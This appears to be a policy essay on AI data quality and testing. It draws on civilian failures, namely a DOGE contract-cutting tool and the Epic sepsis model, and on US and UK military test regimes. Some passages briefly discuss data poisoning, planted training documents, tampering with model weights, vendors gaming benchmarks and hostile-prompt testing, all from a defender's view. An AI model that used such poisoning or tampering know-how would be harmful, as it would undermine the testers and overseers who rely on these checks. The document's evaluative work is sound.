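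Agencies also removed data on sexual orientation in at least 60 cases, although the order doesn't cover it. Melanie Klein, an analyst who tracks the changes, told Mother Jones there was "a sense of over-complying". About 83% of the revisions went through a fast review meant for technical adjustments, with little public notice.

The military counterpart is a database field whose meaning changes without anyone recording the change. An army might start to count a tank as "ready" when it has a crew but no ammunition, or widen its definition of a militant, as an officer said the IDF did with Lavender. The comparison is limited because the US order was public and mostly changed descriptions, whereas an officer who falsifies a readiness report secretly changes the value. The Internet Archive also holds no copies of classified databases, so only people inside the military can compare versions.

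A short note in each file would have prevented much of the confusion. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, anyone who modifies a dataset should describe the change, give the reason and ideally supply both versions. A developer could then map the old categories to the new ones, or at least train on data from the two periods separately.

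### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting body at the time, did part of this work at the VA. Lavingia had no experience of health care or government. He finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool used the label "MUNCHABLE" for contracts that the VA could do without. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its investigation that June.

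The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a government contract contain little more than a summary.

The instructions told the model to spare work that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programmes, loosely described "soft services" and jobs that VA staff could do themselves. ProPublica found that the instructions didn't define diversity programmes or "core medical" services and gave the model no information about how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

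The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The model gave about 1,100 contracts a false value of $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in a public database, and a count of repeated values would have exposed the error in seconds. The tool also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, because the model found none of the details it was searching for and wrongly classified the contract as administrative support.

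The most openly political instruction had little effect. The model flagged very few contracts as diversity programmes, probably because the contracts' opening pages rarely mention such programmes. Nearly every explanation referred instead to direct patient care. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as easy to bring in-house.

The pressure for cuts shows more clearly in how the prompt developed. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to an earlier error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably told him the tool was "not being aggressive enough". If developers correct only the missed cuts, wrongful flags will tend to accumulate. Commanders applied similar pressure when they kept asking for more names from Lavender.

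Lavingia admitted that "mistakes were made" and blamed them partly on a lack of time and on the old model the VA had under contract. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and people reviewed every contract before anyone cancelled it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz praised the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times.

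These checks may have caught many of the errors. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, since reviewers could have chosen the same contracts without it. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts but did not give Congress the details. Before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters. It is unclear whether employees had more time after the tool produced its list. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

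Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. The VA puts the number at 76,000. Assuming half an hour per contract, the review would take 38,000 hours, which about 216 people could do in 22 working days. The department had nearly 500,000 employees. Some contracts would need much longer than half an hour, but the deadline alone doesn't explain why the VA relied on a program that one newcomer wrote in two days.

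A military version of this tool might summarise long target files for a decision-support system. If it read only the first few pages, it could miss an analyst's doubt on page 40 and still produce a confident summary. That fault should be rarer now, since experts told ProPublica that OpenAI already had models that could read more than 50 times as much text. But a longer reading limit doesn't help a model that hasn't been given a definition of what to find. Mistakes are also more dangerous in war, because a commander can't undo a strike the way a department can restore a cancelled contract. They would be harder to catch too, because there's no public database of an enemy's tanks like the one VA staff could use to check a contract's true value.

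### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This figure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays (NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute). Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

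The labels help explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model was trained to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little use to hospitals, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

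These are proxy labels, like the army's list of known militants in Lavender's training data. The sepsis model's inputs made the problem worse because they included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so the alarm warns of a condition the doctor already suspects.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an antibiotic order or blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The early cut-off also left the model with less data, which may account for part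 of the last drop.

In hospital prediction, data leakage means that a test gives a model information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that checks for leakage don't catch a model's reliance on a doctor's order, because the order was already in the record when the model read it. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models received only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used full patient records.

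Epic released a second version in 2022 and switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition" (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals also tune the new version on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays and emergency visits in four health systems, and it beat the first version at every site. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 visits in a fifth system without showing the scores to staff. The table compares the AUROC in these studies with the results for the first version.

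| Model and study | Scores from before the sepsis criteria were met | Scores from before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Kamran and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.75 (before the first lactate test order) |

Version 2 therefore depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is true for blood cultures and antibiotics but hard to reconcile with their result for lactate tests, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

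The alarms are still often wrong. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. Their AUROC figures in the table are for whole hospital stays. When they judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the AUROC was lower, at 0.75 to 0.86.

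Dutta and colleagues also showed how much a model's measured results depend on the choice of label. When they scored the same model on the same patients under three official definitions of sepsis, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

A military counterpart would be a model that warns of enemy attacks. When officers suspect an attack, they order extra drone flights and put units on alert. A model trained on records of those orders could seem to predict attacks when it was only detecting the officers' concern. Testers could check for this as Kamran and colleagues did, by counting only warnings issued before the first such order. But Michigan had 2,552 cases from less than a year, and an army may have only a few dozen comparable attacks. Unlike an infection, an enemy can also learn which preparations trigger a warning and hide them.

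### Why civilian errors are easier to find

Outsiders had access to the evidence in all three cases. Freilich and Kesselheim could use public archives, Lavingia had posted his code online, and a hospital that bought Epic's model could test it on its own patients. Few people can read a classified database, and most of them work for the organisation that an error would embarrass.

Hospitals also learn what happened to the patients the alarm missed. If Michigan's researchers had followed up only the patients who triggered an alert, they would have found 843 cases of sepsis and seen that most alerts were false, but missed the other 1,709 cases. An army that searches only the buildings its model flags similarly doesn't learn what the model missed. It may also know little about the buildings it attacks, because a drone can show that a house has collapsed but not who was inside. If developers label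 every such strike a success, they train the next model to treat those targets as correct.

Civilian checks also have gaps. Epic's alarm had been in use for about three years before the 2021 test, and Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025. They counted a case as sepsis only if the patient received antibiotics and a culture, so their results omit untreated sepsis. When an alert prompts staff to order antibiotics, that order can also help label the patient as having sepsis and make the alert look correct, although sepsis rates at the four health systems did not rise after the new version arrived.

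Some military errors also come to light despite secrecy. Satellite images showed that the record behind the Minab school strike was outdated, but reporters checked the images only after the missile had hit. Outsiders have no similar reason to check a false readiness report until the unit has to fight.

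## How defence ministries test models and data

Outsiders found the errors in the three civilian cases, but few outsiders can examine a classified model, so armed forces depend mostly on their own testers. The United States has detailed rules for testing AI, but in 2025 it cut the office that oversees much of the testing. Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI and leave most of the checking to the organisations that use it.

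### Cuts to the American test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to the watchdog group POGO, troops had previously received inadequately tested weapons, such as the M16 rifle, that failed in combat. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), states that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly. It puts the savings at more than $300 million a year. By May 2026 the department had not given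 Congress an analysis to justify the cuts, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

The Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff before Hegseth ordered its reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the cut to 45 roughly halved it. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30 (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026)). The civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some of them.

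The number of weapon programmes overseen by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. These staff have an interest in getting the lost posts back, but GAO itself concluded that the office's capacity had fallen, although some processes had become simpler. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office said it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Nobody has shown that the cuts let a faulty AI model into service.

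### What the American rules cover

Five months before the cuts, the test office issued a manual for testing AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It tells testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. Each dataset needs a "data card" that documents where the data came from and how people prepared it. Testers must also try data poisoning and watch for changes in the incoming data once the system is in use.

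These rules suit an image recogniser, but the manual excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature, so it does not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil. When the Pentagon gave contracts to four makers of such models in 2025, a reporter asked how it had vetted them. An official cited "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said the government needs the companies' test results and the ability to run tests itself.

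Congress addressed part of this gap in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, summarises its AI provisions:

- Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI that covers threats such as model tampering and attacks through suppliers.
- Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI.
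- Section 1533 called for a team by June 2026 to write performance standards and test procedures for models.
- Sections 1534 and 1535 provide for isolated environments in which to try out AI and a committee on its future.

Section 904 of the same act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties. The deadlines for the security policy and the assessment team have passed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met them.

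Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, points out that the armed services still have no common standard of evidence. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy does not have to read the results before testing the same model again. Security approval for new software also routinely takes three to six months, too long to meet Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release.

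A shared test system could shorten this. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose one under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. They want both an "evaluation harness", which is software that runs the same tests on any vendor's model, and government benchmarks that vendors can't easily game. The harness should work on networks up to top secret, simulate poor connections and send models hostile prompts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*. Companies had until 24 March to respond, and no contract award has become public since.

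Other agencies are building tests too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will grade models on data that only it holds (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which makes it harder for a vendor to train a model on the answers. The National Security Agency has a key role in a new government testing programme, but companies choose whether to take part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

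### What JSP 936 requires in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers language models, decision-support systems and image recognition. It exempts common office tools where the risk is low. It separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do.

Teams must keep separate datasets for training, for testing during development and for a final check by a different team. They must also record each dataset's source and its path from collection to the model. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, training images should come from sensors like those on the finished system. A balanced dataset can include more examples of a rare object than a soldier would encounter, so that the model learns to recognise it. Plans should also cover what happens when data becomes obsolete.

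Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Someone must also be responsible for each factor that affects the result, including the accuracy of the training data. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk. Rules like these could have made one person responsible for keeping the Minab target record current, but only if the record counted as part of an AI system.

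Testing continues after a system enters service. Whenever a team updates a model, it must test the old behaviour as well as the new, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. The team must also monitor the model's performance and operating conditions, and take the system out of use if its behaviour goes outside acceptable bounds. Where the AI supports a risky decision, a subject expert should check its output.

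JSP 936 covers the language models that the American manual leaves out, but gives less detail on testing. Teams that cannot meet a requirement can adapt it if they assess the added risk. The senior officer works for the organisation that wants the system, whereas the American test office was set up to be independent of the programmes it judges. Britain requires an independent ethics check only for larger or riskier projects. The directive is good evidence of what the ministry expects, but it does not show how many teams comply.

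### Tests built around military tasks

Both countries need tests that resemble military work, and few are public. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted studies of language-model benchmarks in a public archive of research papers. The number grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% of the total concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. The simple search used for the count can miss studies that use other words, and classified tests don't appear in public archives. The percentage also doesn't measure the quality of the tests, and a few good ones could be enough.

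CSIS's better argument is that ordinary benchmarks use fixed questions with clean data and clear answers, whereas a planner works with missing reports and an enemy who hides its intentions. CSIS suggests judging a model like a junior staff officer, by whether it understands the commander's intent and copes with ambiguity. It also recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. CSIS is promoting its own set of defence benchmarks, but uplift studies are a sound method regardless of who runs them.

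Testing a model together with its users can expose a fault that a test of the model alone would miss. Suppose officers choose the right supply route in 70% of cases and the model in 80%, but officers using the model reach only 75% because they reject some of its correct advice. A test of the model alone would show a gain of 10 percentage points, twice the real gain of 5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes such a case, in which test pilots often overrode an AI flying system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

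Uplift studies need many cases, however. With 100 cases in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference between scores of 70% and 75% by about six percentage points, more than the gain itself. Each group would need roughly 640 cases before a five-point gain was twice the typical chance error. An army can set that many routing problems, but it would struggle to stage that many realistic battles.

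### Judging people and machines together

In *Fighting with Data* (2026), Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues that a reliability score, the record of how often a model has been right, is not enough for language models. An officer can check whether an image recogniser has found a tank by looking at the picture, but nobody can know in advance whether a language model's plan will work. Pfaff writes that even the result may not show whether the plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a false pattern can succeed.

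If a plan has a 40% chance of success and every alternative has 25%, it is the right choice even though it will probably fail. Because an army fights a battle only once, testers can't repeat it 1,000 times to see the difference in success rates.

Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures fits its setting. Representational fit is how well the arrangement makes the battlefield understandable. Inferential fit is how well it helps people form and test plausible explanations. Adaptive fit is how much their decisions improve with feedback. In Pfaff's example, a model flags armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are guarding something valuable, and search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either idea. Testers could judge whether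 the soldiers considered both explanations and dropped the one that the evidence contradicted, even if the testers never learned the enemy's intention.

This addition is useful because it directs attention to how the staff reached a conclusion. But fit is harder to measure than accuracy, and a staff can reason well from false records. Pfaff also wants machine output to resonate with its users' understanding. That could be misleading in an army where officers inflate their reports, because the output would match what everyone had already written. Reliability scores are still useful for narrow language tasks with a known answer, such as extracting a date from a document.

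### Which check finds which fault

No single test finds every fault. The table matches each one to the check most likely to reveal it.

| Fault | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | Independent ground truth, such as a surprise inspection | Cases that nobody can inspect |
| Stale records | The date of the newest evidence behind each record | Changes since that date |
| Political steering | Paired questions that differ only in political content | A slant that affects both versions equally |
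| Planted data | Provenance records | Falsehoods from a trusted source |
| Tampering | Integrity checks on the model, prompt and data | Changes by someone who can also approve them |

As the earlier readiness example showed, a test on data held back from training does not reveal false labels if the same people labelled that data too. Let *a* be the share of test examples on which the model agrees with the label, *e* the share of labels that are false, and *j* the share of examples on which the model repeats a false label. On yes-or-no questions, the model is right when it agrees with a true label (*a* − *j*) or disagrees with a false one (*e* − *j*), so

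true accuracy = *a* + *e* − 2*j*.

The held-out test measures only *a*. In the readiness example, *a* was 100% while *e* and *j* were both 30%, which gives a true accuracy of 70%. The test can also rank models in the wrong order, leading a developer who trusts it to choose the worse one. If 10% of labels are false, a model that is always correct scores 90%, while one that reproduces every label scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time.

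The American manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, and JSP 936 recommends collecting the final test data separately where possible. Neither requires the labels to come from someone with nothing to gain from them. A tester could follow both and still ask the same commanders for new readiness reports.

Software that watches for changes in incoming data does little to catch stale records, because the fault is that the record has not changed. The entry for the Minab school would have looked stable. If each record carries the date of its evidence, testers can list the oldest records and compare a sample of them with current images.

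Testers can use paired questions to detect steering. They might describe the same attack twice, once by their own army and once by a rival's, and ask the model for the chance of success each time. Suppose the two estimates match in 160 of 200 pairs, and the testers' own side gets the higher estimate in 30 of the other 40. If the army's name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The American manual mentions a related method, differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs but would miss a slant they share. Paired questions would miss a model that overestimated every attack's chance of success. Testers can find that error only by comparing the model's forecasts with known results.

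Provenance records show where each document came from, but not whether it is true. They are most useful after someone has found a planted document, because investigators can then trace everything else from that source and identify the models trained on it. JSP 936 requires these records for all training and test data, including data from suppliers. A company that trained its model on billions of web pages may be unable to provide useful records. A team that still wanted to use the model would have to assess and manage the added risk, which is a weaker safeguard against planted documents than knowing where the data came from.

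Tampering is the easiest fault to test for, since a changed file no longer matches its original hash. But military testers may not have access to the file. Anthropic told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it does not share its models' parameters. A vendor can publish a hash without revealing the parameters, but military staff would still need a trusted way to compute the hash of the running file. In early 2026, the Pentagon issued a manual on cyber testing during development for all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). A single test before deployment would not catch an intruder who arrived afterwards.

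### The cost of slow testing

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. If a tool warns soldiers of drones, some will die without it during each month of testing. An enemy may also field its own version first. And if approval takes six months, the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the tests take. Suppose a working tool saves ten lives a month, a faulty one causes 40 deaths a month, and there is a 10% chance that the tool is faulty. Using it at once saves five lives a month on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). A test that always finds the fault raises the average to nine, because the army would not use a faulty tool, but the tool saves nobody during the test. If the vendor replaces the model after six months, testing first saves more lives than using the tool at once only if the test takes less than about 2.7 months.

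These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on the risk. A program that summarises travel forms can do little harm, so staff can use it while testing continues. A longer test is worthwhile for a target recogniser whose mistakes nobody would notice in combat.

The best reply to Hegseth is that testing need not be slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. They involve testers early, a practice largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for its main weapon programmes. A fault is usually cheaper to fix in a prototype than in a finished system. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Cutting the test office makes this approach harder, because early and repeated testing needs more testers.

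Fast-track programmes can avoid the office's oversight altogether. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a route that skips some of the usual buying steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff told GAO they feared the armed services could use this route to avoid realistic tests.

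### Who can report a bad result

A tester who finds a fault must also be able to tell someone with the power to act. In the United States, the test office can report directly to Congress, which offers some protection. But Hegseth chose its acting director, Carroll Quade, in the same memo that ordered the cuts, and limited the office to one senior civilian. GAO found that the office's senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A more junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a favoured system doesn't work.

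The public also sees less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Pentagon called a security measure. POGO found in mid-August that many of the files were still online for anyone who knew the address, and argues that the removal breaks laws requiring a public, unclassified report. Staff did speak to GAO's auditors about the effects of the cuts, so criticism can still reach people outside the office.

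In Britain, JSP 936 requires organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss problems with an AI system. The aim is right, but the requirement is hard to enforce when a tester's next promotion depends on the commander who wants the system. Each organisation's own board writes its annual assurance statements, which go to a senior ministry official.

Officials can deploy a model even after people report bad results. The Pentagon put Grok on its networks despite concerns in the National Security Agency's classified review and in memos from its own responsible AI team. The Pentagon's monthly waiver board can also set aside test rules that are not in statute. An official who overrides a bad result should therefore have to explain why in a signed statement and send it to someone outside the programme, such as a congressional committee that can read classified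 papers.

A ministry could also test whether bad news reaches the minister. Someone outside the programme would plant a fault in a model and give the model to a test team. The ministry would then compare the testers' notes with the report the minister receives. If the fault appears in the notes but not in the report, someone between the testers and the minister left it out, and a better benchmark would not solve that problem.
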